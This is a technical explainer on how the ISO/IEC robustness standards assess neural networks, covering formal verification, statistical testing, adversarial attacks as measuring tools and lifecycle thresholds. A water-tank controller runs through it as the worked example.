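The method is exact here only because both units stay on. If a unit's input $z$ can lie anywhere between −1 and 3, its output follows a bent line, which the method has to enclose. It commonly uses the triangle between the bent line and the straight line $0.75(z + 1)$. At $z = 0$, the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.75. Such gaps can add up from layer to layer, so the analysis of a deep network can be inconclusive even though each enclosure is tight.

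Branch and bound closes the gaps by dividing the problem into pieces. If the tank's engineer has only interval arithmetic but divides the pressure range into four strips of 0.05 bar, the computed lower end of $y$ rises to 0.05 in every strip, which proves the property. Dividing the level range does not help, because the lowest strip still gives −0.1 however thin it is. A tool therefore needs a good rule for choosing where to divide. The strongest tools in 2026 combine branch and bound with linear bounds similar to the triangle's sides, and run thousands of pieces in parallel on a graphics processor.

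Each of these methods checks whether a property holds in a given region, and repeating the check with regions of different sizes can also show how large the region can be. In Part 1, CEN-CENELEC lists solvers, optimisation and abstract interpretation as ways to prove a "maximum stable space", the largest region in which a property holds. An engineer can try a change of 0.2, then 0.1, then 0.15, halving the gap each time. The search settles at 0.15 with a solver and at 0.075 with plain intervals. The published size of a stable region therefore depends on the tool as well as the network.

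### Reachability analysis and model checking

To prove a reachability property, reachability analysis passes the whole set of starting states through the network and the environment model, and repeats this at every step.

Precision matters more here because errors in each step carry over to the next. To show that the tank never overflows for starting levels from 0.25 to 0.5 metres, the earlier proof treated levels above and below 0.35 metres separately. Without this split, an analysis can determine only that the label could be A or B, so it allows every level to rise or fall by 0.1 metres and produces a range of 0.15 to 0.6 metres. The tank overflows at 0.6 metres, so the analysis raises a false alarm.

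The successful proof needed only one step, because the water never leaves the range it started in. Some of the contest's benchmarks use this shortcut on control tasks in which two to six numbers describe the state. The tools must determine whether there is a set of safe states that the controlled system never leaves. Three tools settled all 12 cases, with six proofs and six counterexamples.

ISO/IEC reserves "reachability" for analysis over many steps in an environment, but tool developers also use "reachability analysis" in a narrower sense. In the descriptions of the tools CORA and NNV, it can mean calculating the set of outputs that a network produces in a single pass. A supplier who reports a reachability analysis of a braking controller may therefore have checked individual commands but not whether the car stops.

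Model checking explores the states of a system one by one, which is practical if their number is finite and small enough to check. If the tank's sensor rounds the level to whole centimetres, there are 26 levels from 0.25 to 0.5 metres, and a program can compute the next level from each and confirm that none leads to an overflow.

### Which methods suit which networks

In Part 2, ISO/IEC sorts the available methods by the architecture of the network.

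| Type of network | What distinguishes it | Methods named in Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise linear | Units such as $\max(0, z)$, made of straight pieces | SMT solvers, MILP, linear bounds such as CROWN |
| Binarized | Two-valued numbers | Boolean satisfiability, integer linear programming |
| Recurrent | An internal state that it updates as it reads a sequence | Model checking, abstract interpretation |
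| Transformer | Self-attention, which weighs parts of the input against each other | Splitting each layer into sub-layers of simpler operations |

The definition of binarized networks doesn't match the method described for them. Clause 3 defines these networks as having "primarily binary" parameters, while clause 6 describes networks whose activations, the signals between units, are all binary. The method turns the whole network into a formula of true and false statements, so the activations must be binary. An engineer whose network has binary weights but non-binary activations therefore can't use the method, even though the network fits the definition.

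For recurrent networks, a program trains a finite-state "shadow model" to imitate the network, and the model checker examines the shadow model instead. A proof then applies to the network only to the extent that the imitation is faithful, so an assessor should also ask for evidence that the shadow model behaves like the network.

ISO/IEC states that most current networks are piecewise linear and that self-attention is the hardest part of a transformer to verify. The first statement has become outdated since 2023 because transformers, which aren't piecewise linear, have spread into many of the fields that use neural networks.

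### ACAS Xu as a test case

The prototype networks for the ACAS Xu collision avoidance system have served as a benchmark since 2017. Each of the 45 networks has 300 units in six layers and scores five possible manoeuvres. The contest checks four properties on every network and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 checks.

In the original experiments, individual questions took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, the time limit was 116 seconds per question. Three tools answered all 186 questions, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47, and the winner needed less than 2.5 seconds for each of the first nine.

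Most of the counterexamples probably concern the property that 35 networks already failed in 2017. The researchers considered that failure acceptable, so the counterexamples don't measure how dangerous the networks would be in flight. The benchmark can still reveal a faulty tool, but it no longer distinguishes between the best ones.

### What tools could verify in 2026

The 2026 contest had 13 tools from 11 teams and 24 benchmarks in its regular track. The 2025 contest had 8 teams and 16 regular benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each question, and the limits should total at most six hours per benchmark.

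The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%. The table shows its results on seven of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Time limit per question | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
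| Traffic signs, binarized networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The overall 94% makes the tool look somewhat better than it is, because almost a third of all questions come from the sentence benchmark, whose networks are tiny. Without that benchmark, the share falls to 91%. The winning team also proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, and some proposers simplified their networks so that tools could handle them.

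Other choices make the questions harder than everyday ones. The transformer benchmark and the two benchmarks of small photographs exclude pictures for which a basic method finds a proof. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that tries an attack and then computes linear bounds, still answered 46% of all questions. A developer can therefore get useful results for many networks of moderate size without specialist knowledge.

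The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool solved every verification problem for the network with 138 million parameters, but only 62% of those for transformers a thousandth of its size. This is partly because the transformers use self-attention. The range of inputs each problem covers also matters, and some of the problems for the large network allow only a single pixel to change.

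One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. This result needs independent checking because the benchmark's proposers had removed the pictures for which they could find a counterexample. A program that answered "proved" every time could therefore also have scored 100%, and the proposers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools.

### The objection about scale

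ISO/IEC acknowledges in Part 2 that formal methods can have problems with scale, and theory suggests why. One of the contest's benchmarks turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle has up to 100 true/false variables and a list of conditions, and the network can produce a certain output only if some combination of values satisfies every condition. A method that quickly verified every network would also quickly solve every such puzzle, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

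This argument concerns the worst case. Four tools solved all 100 of these verification problems, and the time needed for ACAS Xu fell from days to seconds. Faster hardware explains part of this speedup, as do better bounds and better rules for splitting the problem into smaller ones.

Developers can also train a network to make proofs easier, and Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way. The tool α,β-CROWN settled 95% of 60,000 questions, with up to 1,000 seconds for each. This training reduces accuracy. On small photographs in ten classes, one of these networks labels 83.5% of unchanged pictures correctly. The tool can prove the correct label for 66.0% when every pixel value may change by up to 2 on a scale of 255. For a second network of the same design that has to withstand changes of up to 8, the figures drop to 57.2% and 35.5%.

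For a wider version of the first network, the tool proved the correct label for 60.3% of the pictures and ran out of time on another 14.3%. Because those cases are undecided, the true share is somewhere between 60.3% and 74.6%, and a supplier who reports only the lower number gives a cautious lower bound.

When a proof is not feasible, a developer can use weaker evidence. *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems* (Ibn Khedher, Awadid et al.) proposes a three-stage procedure that begins with formal evaluation and uses adversarial attacks if that fails. For large networks, NNV offers a statistical technique that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Combining different kinds of evidence is reasonable as long as the report shows which kind supports each claim.

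The objection therefore holds for some networks but not all. A buyer of a small controller with five inputs can ask for a proof today. For a large vision system, the buyer can ask for proofs about particular pictures and small changes to them, though some questions will probably remain undecided.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the region specified in the requirement. In a benchmark for indoor robots, the winner settled 99 of 100 questions about whether a moving camera changes the label, but the questions covered only movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A robot rolling over a door sill moves its camera more than this, so the results do not establish whether the label would change in that case.

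The requirement may also be the wrong one. In the sentence benchmark, a language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the tool then checks a small classifier on a box drawn around several rewordings of one sentence. The box can contain points that no sentence produces, so a counterexample may be harmless. It can also miss a rewording that nobody thought of, and the classifier may get that rewording wrong even after a successful proof.

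Everything outside the model is also unproved, including the lens, the program that crops the picture and the valve that acts on the label. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), a draft technical specification, covers whole systems, including the parts that contain no AI, and includes simulation and evaluation alongside formal methods.

Computers also round their numbers, while most proofs assume exact arithmetic. In exact arithmetic, the tank controller's $y$ is zero at 1 bar and 0.35 metres, so the tank fills. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, the result depends on the order of operations. If the computer subtracts $h_2$ from $h_1$ and then subtracts 0.7, it gets about $10^{-16}$, which is positive, so the tank drains. If it adds 0.7 to $h_2$ first and subtracts the sum from $h_1$, it gets zero and the tank fills.

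Rounding errors this small can't invalidate the proof for changes of up to 0.1, because $y$ never falls below 0.1 there. They matter where $y$ is close to the limit, and they can be much bigger in large networks. In the contest, a counterexample has to lie exactly inside the region, and a reference program recalculates its output. If that output misses the condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but the organisers don't mark another tool's opposing proof as wrong. Two tools can therefore both earn points for contradictory answers to the same question.

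Finally, the program that produces the proof can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and Agate, an early prototype, did so 955 times, largely because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with no recorded errors.

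A user can check a counterexample by running the network once, but when a tool reports "proved", it usually provides no proof that the user can check. Researchers are working on tools that also write out the proof steps so that a separate, much simpler program can check them. The organisers name this as a long-term goal. Until tools do this routinely, an assessor can at least run two independent tools and compare their results.

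## Measuring robustness by testing and statistics

When an assessor cannot prove that a network is robust, they can run it on many inputs and count the failures. The result is an estimate whose accuracy depends on how many inputs the assessor tries and how they were chosen. In Part 1, ISO/IEC calls statistical methods the most common way to assess robustness. The draft of Part 3 describes five main measures.

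| Measure | What the assessor calculates | Decision rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | The score under normal conditions minus the score under changed conditions | Robust if the drop is below a threshold |
| Failure rate | The share of targeted tests that the network fails | Robust if the rate is below a threshold |
| Probability of violation | The chance that a random input from a chosen region breaks a property | Robust if the probability is below a critical value |
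| Separability | An estimate of the smallest input change that alters the decision | None |
| Curvature | How sharply the shape formed by the network's outputs bends | None |

ISO/IEC recommends using separability and curvature only to compare models. Because this is only a recommendation, a supplier can still present one of these figures as an absolute measure.

### Performance drop

The assessor picks a measure that suits the task, calculates it on normal data and again on changed data, and finds the difference between the two results. One change ISO/IEC suggests is power line noise in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Suppose a network that sorts ECGs into normal and abnormal is right on 950 of 1,000 clean recordings and 920 of 1,000 noisy ones. Its accuracy drops by 3 percentage points, so it passes if the threshold for the drop is 5 points.

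If the clean and noisy recordings come from different patients, part of the measured drop may be due to chance. A standard 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 0.8 to 5.2 points, so the true drop could be above the threshold. The draft's rule does not account for this uncertainty because it compares only the measured drop with the threshold.

The tester can shrink the margin by adding noise to the same 1,000 clean recordings. If 40 answers change from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, the drop is still 3 points, but the interval is now about 1.6 to 4.4, entirely below 5.

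The network changed its answer on 50 recordings, but the performance drop doesn't reflect all of these changes because ten lucky corrections cancelled out ten of the new mistakes. A stability test on the same data would give a failure rate of 5%. With a limit of 4 for both measures, the network would pass on performance drop but fail on stability.

### Failure rate on targeted tests

A targeted test applies one known change to the input and checks for one expected response. ISO/IEC takes its examples from CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language software. One test imitates typos by randomly swapping neighbouring characters in a large set of sentences. Another adds random web addresses to the end of social media posts. In both tests, a change in the output counts as a failure. If 18 of 1,000 posts get a different label, the failure rate is 1.8%, so the software passes if the threshold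 is 2%.

This technique, called metamorphic testing, compares the network's outputs with each other, so nobody needs to know the correct label for any of the posts. That makes large tests easier to run, but a program that calls every post positive would pass all of them. A buyer should therefore ask for the network's accuracy as well.

The automatic change can also alter the meaning. Swapping two letters turns "a sacred place" into "a scared place", and a program that rates the mood of a text should probably rate the two phrases differently. A tester can have people read a sample of the changed sentences to estimate how many of the apparent failures are correct answers.

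The draft's rule applies to each test separately, which matters when a supplier combines the results. If the network fails 1% of 9,000 tests with web addresses and 20% of 1,000 tests with typos, the combined failure rate is only 2.9%, because there are nine times as many of the easier web address tests.

### Three kinds of dataset

In a statistical assessment, the data define the perturbation, so the choice of data affects what the result means. The ISO/IEC draft distinguishes three kinds of dataset.

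A common dataset is a single collection of ordinary inputs, similar to those the system will receive in use. It suits tests in which a program changes the inputs, such as the typo test.

Instance-level contrastive data consist of pairs of one normal and one abnormal input, which ideally differ only in the condition under test. For a speech recogniser in a car, a pair could be two recordings of the same driver reading the same sentence, one with the engine off and one with it on. The tester could also add engine noise to the quiet recording by computer, which is cheaper. But people raise their voices in a noisy car, so the artificial version may not sound like the real one.

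Set-level contrastive data consist of two separate collections, one normal and one abnormal, which may differ in size and source. Such data are often the only option for accents, because hardly anyone can read the same sentence convincingly in both Hanover and Viennese German.

Two separately collected test sets can differ in more than one way. Suppose a recogniser gets 95% of the words right in German recordings and 88% in Austrian ones. If the Austrian speakers used telephones and the Germans used studio microphones, the 7-point drop reflects both the accent and the telephone. On a third set, of Germans on the telephone, the recogniser might get 91% right. The telephone would then account for 4 points and the accent for about 3, if the two effects add up.

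ISO/IEC requires the condition under test to be the "main difference" between the two collections. In this example it isn't, so the comparison would violate that requirement. But an assessor can find this out only by asking how the supplier made the recordings.

### Sampling the tank controller

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed measuring robustness by the probability that a network violates a property. They objected that a yes-or-no proof does not show how robust a network is once someone has found a counterexample. They also argued that most applications can accept some risk, so it is enough to show that failures are sufficiently rare.

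Their measure needs a network, a function $s$ that is zero or more when an input $x$ violates the property, and an input model $p$, which describes how likely each input is:

$$P = \int \mathbb{1}\{s(x) \ge 0\}\; p(x)\, dx$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the integral is the total probability of the inputs that fail.

The tank controller is simple enough to calculate this exactly. It starts at a pressure of 1 bar and a level of 0.5 metres, where the label is A, and the label changes to B at 0.35 metres or below. With changes of up to 0.2, the level lies between 0.3 and 0.7 metres. If every value in that range is equally likely, the probability of violation is

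$$P = \frac{0.35 - 0.3}{0.7 - 0.3} = 12.5\%$$

A formal method shows only that the property fails for changes of up to 0.2, while the probability also shows how often it fails, which is for one input in eight.

Whether that is good enough depends on the critical probability, which an organisation has to set in advance. With the same network and sensor errors, the controller is robust at a critical probability of 15% but not at 10%.

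For a larger network, nobody can calculate $P$ by hand, so the assessor estimates it by drawing $n$ random inputs and dividing the number of failures by $n$. All the inputs can pass by chance. With 20 inputs for the tank, the probability of this is $0.875^{20}$, or about 7%.

The draft's rule for failure rates compares the measured rate with the threshold, but it doesn't specify a number of tests or a confidence level. The table shows how often the tank controller would pass if an assessor applied the same rule to a sample. The controller should fail at the 10% threshold and pass at the 15% threshold.

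| Number of random tests | Passes at 10% | Passes at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27% | 54% |
| 100 | 18% | 74% |
| 1,000 | Under 1% | 99% |

With 20 tests, the verdict at 15% is hardly better than a coin toss, and choosing the best of several batches makes it less reliable. Part 1 allows a team that misses its objectives to return to an earlier step and re-plan the tests, which is sensible after a real change to the network. But a supplier who runs five batches of 20 tests on an unchanged controller and submits the best one has a 79% chance of passing at 10%. An assessor should therefore ask how many batches the supplier ran.

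### What zero failures support

If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that is still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Twenty passes out of 20 therefore support a failure rate of at most about 14%, or 15% by the shortcut. That is enough for a critical probability of 15% but not for 10%. A critical probability of 10% requires 29 tests without a failure, 1% requires 299, and one in a million requires about 3 million.

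The formula works only if the tests are independent. Three thousand frames from one drive through fog don't count as 3,000 independent tests, because neighbouring frames are almost the same picture. If the network handles one correctly, it will probably handle the next one too.

The probability of violation also applies only to the chosen input distribution and is meaningless without it. If small sensor errors are more common than large ones, with a probability density that falls linearly from its peak at zero error to zero at 0.2, the probability of violation drops from 12.5% to about 3%, and the controller meets the 10% threshold. An attacker who controls the sensor can cause a violation every time.

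### Finding rare failures

Plain sampling becomes impractical when failures are very rare. If one input in a million fails, an assessor needs 100 million tests to observe about 100 failures.

Webb and colleagues adapted an older technique called multi-level splitting, which turns one rare event into a chain of common ones. On the tank, it would work roughly like this:

1. The program draws 1,000 random inputs and ranks them by how close they are to a failure. It keeps the closer half, which have levels below about 0.5 metres.
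2. It copies the remaining inputs at random until it has 1,000 again. It then moves each copy by small random steps and rejects any step that goes back above 0.5 metres.
3. About half of the new inputs lie below 0.4 metres. The program keeps these and repeats the copying and moving.
4. About half of the next 1,000 lie at or below 0.35 metres, where the label is B.

Multiplying the shares gives $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 12.5\%$, the correct answer. Such an elaborate method is unnecessary for the tank but might be needed for a rarer failure. Twenty halvings are enough to reach a probability of one in a million. With 1,000 inputs per stage and ten moves for each input, this takes about 200,000 runs of the network instead of 100 million.

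The halving would go on forever if the network never failed, so the program stops and reports zero when its estimate falls below a preset minimum. This result is weaker than a proof because the program relies on the ranking to find failures, and it may miss an isolated pocket of them if the nearby inputs show no sign of failure. When the program does find a failure, it returns the input as a counterexample.

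Webb and colleagues also argued that formal verification did not scale to common image classifiers. That was fair in 2018, but verification tools have since handled some much larger networks. Sampling still has the advantage of working on any network that can be run.

The ISO/IEC draft cites this method but describes it inaccurately. According to the draft, the splitting divides the input space, but it divides the score that measures closeness to failure. The draft also contrasts such methods with targeted tests, in which "the perturbation is known in advance". This method, too, requires a complete description of the perturbation, the input model, before it can start. An assessor who takes the draft literally might wrongly expect the method to discover which perturbations matter.

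The draft's other example is a 2021 paper by Tit, Furon and Rousset, which frames local robustness as a hypothesis test. A network counts as locally robust if its estimated probability of failure is below a critical level. The method also uses simulation to generate rare failures.

### Separability and the smallest harmful change

A separability measure estimates how far an input can move before the decision changes. The example in the draft divides the gap between the network's score and the score at which the label changes by the fastest rate at which the score can change nearby. For the tank, this again gives a limit of 0.15.

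In a large network, the fastest rate is hard to find. The method therefore measures the rate at many random points and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of record values, to estimate it. Engineers use the same theory to estimate the worst flood in a thousand years from a few decades of river levels. The result is meant as a lower bound on the size of a change that can alter the decision.

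In 2018, Ian Goodfellow criticised CLEVER, an earlier method of this kind. Webb and colleagues report that its estimated lower bound is often larger than a change already known to fool the network, so it can't be a lower bound. They add that CLEVER doesn't apply to networks with discontinuous outputs.

The tank shows how such a mistake can happen. Suppose a second controller first rounds the water level to the nearest 0.1 metres. Like the original, it drains above 0.35 metres and fills below. But its output changes in steps, so the rate of change with the level is zero at almost every point. A program that samples this rate will report that no change in the level can alter the label, when a drop of 0.15 metres is enough.

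CLEVER's developers later extended it to networks with steps of this kind. The extension replaces the step with a smooth approximation when calculating the rates. This helps only if the assessor knows the step is there.

The draft's advice to use such estimates only for comparisons doesn't solve the problem either. If an assessor compares the two tank controllers, the one that rounds will look infinitely more robust than the original, although both give the same labels.

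Even an exact figure for the smallest harmful change can be misleading, because it leaves out how common such changes are. Suppose a third controller gives the wrong label only when the level is between 0.489 and 0.490 metres. A change of 0.01 metres can make it fail, compared with 0.15 metres for the original. But within the same range of 0.2 metres in each direction, it fails for just 0.25% of random inputs, while the original fails for 12.5%. The original is therefore the better choice for a buyer worried about attackers, but the third controller is better if the concern is ordinary sensor noise.

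### Curvature

The curvature measure relies on the assumption that real data form a simple shape, called a manifold, inside the huge space of possible inputs. If a camera circles a parked car, each picture has thousands of pixel values, but a single number, the camera's angle, determines them all, so the pictures form a loop.

A network turns the loop of pictures into another shape made of outputs. ISO/IEC argues in the draft that a simpler output shape, with less curvature, means a more robust network. Its example is a method Sekmen and Bilgin published in 2024, which uses the shapes of both the training data and the outputs.

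The argument leaves out the distance to the point where the label changes. As the water level varies around 0.5 metres, the tank controller's output follows a straight line, which has no curvature. If an engineer replaces the constant 0.7 with 0.98, the line is still straight, but a drop of 0.01 metres is now enough to change the label, so the controller is much less stable even though its curvature is the same.

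This example shows that low curvature alone can't establish robustness, which supports the draft's advice not to use the measure on its own. It doesn't show that the method fails in practice, because a controller with one output is far simpler than an image classifier.

### Confidence is not correctness

The draft also suggests two ways to measure robustness through a network's uncertainty. One is Shannon entropy, which is low when the network assigns nearly all the probability to one class:

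$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

For two classes, probabilities of 60% and 40% give an entropy of 0.97 bits, and 99% and 1% give 0.08. According to ISO/IEC, lower entropy across all predictions suggests greater robustness.

But entropy measures a network's confidence, which can be high even when its answers are wrong. The "no tumour" program could report 100% confidence for every scan, which gives an entropy of zero, the best possible value.

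A developer can also lower the entropy without changing any decisions. If the tank controller turns $y$ into a probability with the usual formula, $1/(1+e^{-y})$, its entropy at the starting point is 0.98 bits. If the developer multiplies $y$ by 10, the entropy falls to 0.28 bits.

The other suggestion is Monte Carlo dropout. The assessor runs the same input many times, switching off a different random selection of units each time, and checks how much the outputs vary. Because this method changes the network and not the input, it can reveal that the network's output is uncertain for foggy pictures only if the test data include them.

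Either measure can be a useful warning. If entropy rises when fog appears, the system can hand control to a person. To use entropy this way, the developer has to show that high entropy accompanies mistakes, which requires test data with known correct answers.

### Cross-validation

In cross-validation, a developer divides the data into equal parts called folds, trains a network on all but one of them, and tests it on the remaining one. The developer repeats this until every fold has been the test set once. According to the ISO/IEC draft, little variation in the scores suggests that the model is robust.

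This procedure varies the training data but not the conditions of use. If a developer has only daytime photographs, every fold contains only daytime photographs. With five folds, the networks might all score between 94% and 96% and still fail at night. The procedure also tests five different networks, while the customer usually receives a sixth, trained on all the data.

The same applies to bootstrap resampling, also in the draft, in which the developer retrains the network on random selections from the original data. Both techniques usefully show whether training gives consistent results, but they don't measure robustness to fog.

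ISO/IEC acknowledges that cross-validation gives only a rough estimate of how well performance can be maintained. A developer can make the estimate more informative by giving each condition its own fold. For example, if each fold contains the scans from one hospital, every test uses scans from a hospital that was not in the training data, and the variation between scores gives some indication of how performance may vary at new hospitals.

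### Attacks as measuring tools

To measure adversarial robustness, ISO/IEC suggests setting a maximum change to each input, attacking within that limit, and counting how many inputs the network misclassifies. The draft lists the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) as possible attacks.

FGSM takes a single step, which moves every input value by the full amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the network's error:

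$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \text{error}(x)\big)$$

In the tank example, lowering the level reduces $y$, but changing the pressure has no effect. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the attack lowers the level to 0.3 metres, which changes the label.

PGD takes many smaller steps, recalculating the direction after each one and pulling the input back whenever it leaves the permitted region. It is usually stronger because the best direction at the start may not be the best one halfway.

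A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, since a better attack might succeed. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly. FGSM fools it on 20 of those, which leaves 70. PGD fools it on 45 of the same 90, which leaves 45. Robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the network gets right under every permitted change, is therefore at most 45%. If a verification tool then proves the correct label for 35 of the pictures, robust accuracy is between 35% and 45%. Wang and colleagues write that adversarial testing gives upper bounds on adversarial robustness and formal verification gives lower bounds.

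A supplier can therefore get a better result by choosing a weak attack. In the example, a supplier that used only FGSM would report 70%. The draft doesn't set a minimum attack strength, so this report would still follow its description.

An attack can also fail on a network that isn't robust. For the tank controller that rounds the level, FGSM computes a rate of change of zero and leaves the input unchanged, so the controller appears to withstand every FGSM attack. But one in eight random changes of up to 0.2 alters the label, so 20 random guesses find a failure 93% of the time.

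Researchers responded to such problems with AutoAttack, a 2020 package that runs four attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients. It counts a picture as a failure if any of the four succeeds. RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, uses the package so that developers can't choose the attack that suits them. The result is still only an upper bound on the network's robustness, because an attack designed specifically for that network may succeed where these four fail.

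The draft lists "Mechanistic Interpretability techniques of trace variation analysis" next to FGSM and PGD. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the parts of a network compute, and it doesn't by itself change any input. An assessor who receives a report based on such techniques should ask which changed inputs the supplier tested.

### Field trials and expert judgement

Part 1 also covers empirical methods, which rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says they assess a system in actual or simulated situations. Its description of the formal methods in Part 1 is less accurate, because it says they measure performance "against sets of fixed metrics" when they are methods of proof.

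ISO/IEC distinguishes statistical from empirical methods by whether someone else can repeat the measurement. A statistical method gives the same result on the same data, but an empirical method may not, because it can include a person's opinion. ISO/IEC advises that both are usually necessary.

The contents list in CEN-CENELEC's edition of Part 1 names three empirical methods: field trials, a posteriori testing and benchmarking.

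A field trial tests a new system in the situation it is meant for, possibly with a limited group of users. The definition includes how people use the system as well as its surroundings. The bibliography of Part 1, reproduced in the Russian edition, ГОСТ Р's *Информационные технологии (ИТ). Интеллект искусственный. Оценка робастности нейронных сетей* (2022), lists trials of automated border control at Stansted Airport, a robot in a railway station, and advice on when to spray Irish wheat against fungus. It also lists the study of Thai eye clinics in which poor lighting made many images impossible to grade.

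That study shows why a developer needs field trials, which can reveal changes that nobody thought to include in a targeted test. But a trial covers only the conditions that occur while it runs. A delivery robot that works perfectly for three weeks in May has not been tested in snow. When something goes wrong in a trial, several conditions may have changed at once, so the developer may need a targeted test to find the cause.

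In a posteriori testing, people judge the outputs after the system has produced them. This suits tasks such as translation, where nobody can list every acceptable answer in advance. To measure robustness to noise, a developer could ask translators to rate translations of clean and noisy speech. The translators shouldn't know which is which, because they might be harsher on translations they expect to be bad. They will also disagree, so each translation needs ratings from several of them.

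### Benchmarks and rankings

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that different developers can run on their own models. Tamponi and colleagues value benchmarks because they allow reproducible comparisons under shared conditions. This reproducibility is hard to reconcile with Part 1, which classifies benchmarking as an empirical method. By ISO/IEC's own distinction, a benchmark with fixed images and a fixed formula is a statistical method, since anyone can repeat it and get the same number.

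ImageNet-C, published in 2019, is an early example for natural perturbations. It contains photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, at five levels of severity. Its two scores use AlexNet, a network from 2012, as a reference. For each kind of corruption, the absolute score divides the model's error rate on corrupted pictures by AlexNet's. The relative score first subtracts each network's error rate on clean pictures:

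$$\text{absolute} = \frac{E_{\text{corrupted}}}{E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{corrupted}}} \qquad\qquad \text{relative} = \frac{E_{\text{corrupted}} - E_{\text{clean}}}{E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{corrupted}} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Lower is better for both, but they can rank the same models differently, as these invented error rates show:

| Network | Error on clean pictures | Error in fog | Absolute score | Relative score |
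|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 44% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Older model | 30% | 60% | 75% | 83% |
| Newer model | 20% | 54% | 68% | 94% |

The newer model makes fewer mistakes in fog, so it has the better absolute score, but it loses more of its original accuracy, so its relative score is worse. The same conflict arose between models A and B, where the more accurate model lost more in fog. The relative score is closer to ISO/IEC's definition of robustness, but a driver in fog cares more about the absolute score.

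A ranking also depends on which conditions the benchmark includes and how it weights them. If one model handles noise well and another handles fog well, a benchmark with four kinds of noise and one kind of fog will favour the first, even if the buyer's cameras produce hardly any noise. The bibliography of Part 1 includes the 2018 paper *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*. A buyer can reduce the problem by asking for the score on each condition and weighting it by how often that condition occurs where the system will run.

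## Goals and thresholds over the life of a system

Someone must decide which value counts as a pass before a measured performance drop or failure rate can be used to judge a system. Part 1 of the ISO/IEC series describes how to organise a single assessment around such a decision. The draft of Part 3 spreads the assessment work over the system's whole life, from the first plans to retirement.

### One assessment in six steps

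Suppose a company builds a network that labels masses in mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, as malignant or benign. ISO/IEC divides the assessment in Part 1 into six steps, which the company could carry out like this:

1. State the goals. Recall, the share of cancers that the network labels malignant, should hold up on scans with low contrast.
2. Plan the testing. The company writes a testing protocol with the reasons, design, methods and record-keeping.
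3. Conduct the tests, in the real world, in a simulation or both.
4. Analyse the outcome with the measures from step 1. Recall is 92% on normal scans and 88% on low-contrast scans.
5. Interpret the results. Radiologists might find that most of the additional missed cancers were in dense breast tissue.
6. Decide whether the network has met the objective.

If it hasn't, the team returns to whichever earlier step needs correcting. It may set new goals or change the measure. Changing the measure is sensible if the original was unsuitable, but a team could also do it because it dislikes the result. For example, if one mass in five is malignant and results for the benign ones are unchanged, a 4-point drop in recall lowers accuracy by only 0.8 points, so switching from recall to accuracy could turn a failure into a pass.

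The testing protocol offers some protection because an assessor can ask for its first dated version and check whether the measures have changed since. For the protocol's contents, ISO/IEC refers to the plan that a medical device maker writes before a clinical investigation.

### Duties at each stage

The Part 3 draft contains many requirements, while Part 1 has none. Throughout a system's life, ISO/IEC requires the organisation to identify, document and evaluate risks to robustness. The table lists the main duties for each stage.

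| Stage | Required ("shall") | Advised ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Specify robustness objectives and measures; set thresholds and justify them | Derive perturbations from the intended domain; describe their type, variability and intensity |
| Design and development | Describe the data; set any missing thresholds, and new ones for new risks | – |
| Verification and validation | Cover as much of the domain as possible; test perturbations separately where possible, and in meaningful combinations | Keep test data independent of training data |
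| Deployment | In any check of changed arithmetic, consider each operation and any reordering of calculations | Check that the change doesn't violate the thresholds |
| Operation and monitoring | Regularly collect representative data and apply the same thresholds, as often as the risk warrants | – |
| Continuous validation, for networks that keep learning | Test on both new and earlier data; record the results | – |
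| Re-evaluation, if planned | Repeat the earlier assessments; document how the network and the domain have changed | Use data that represent the domain at that time |
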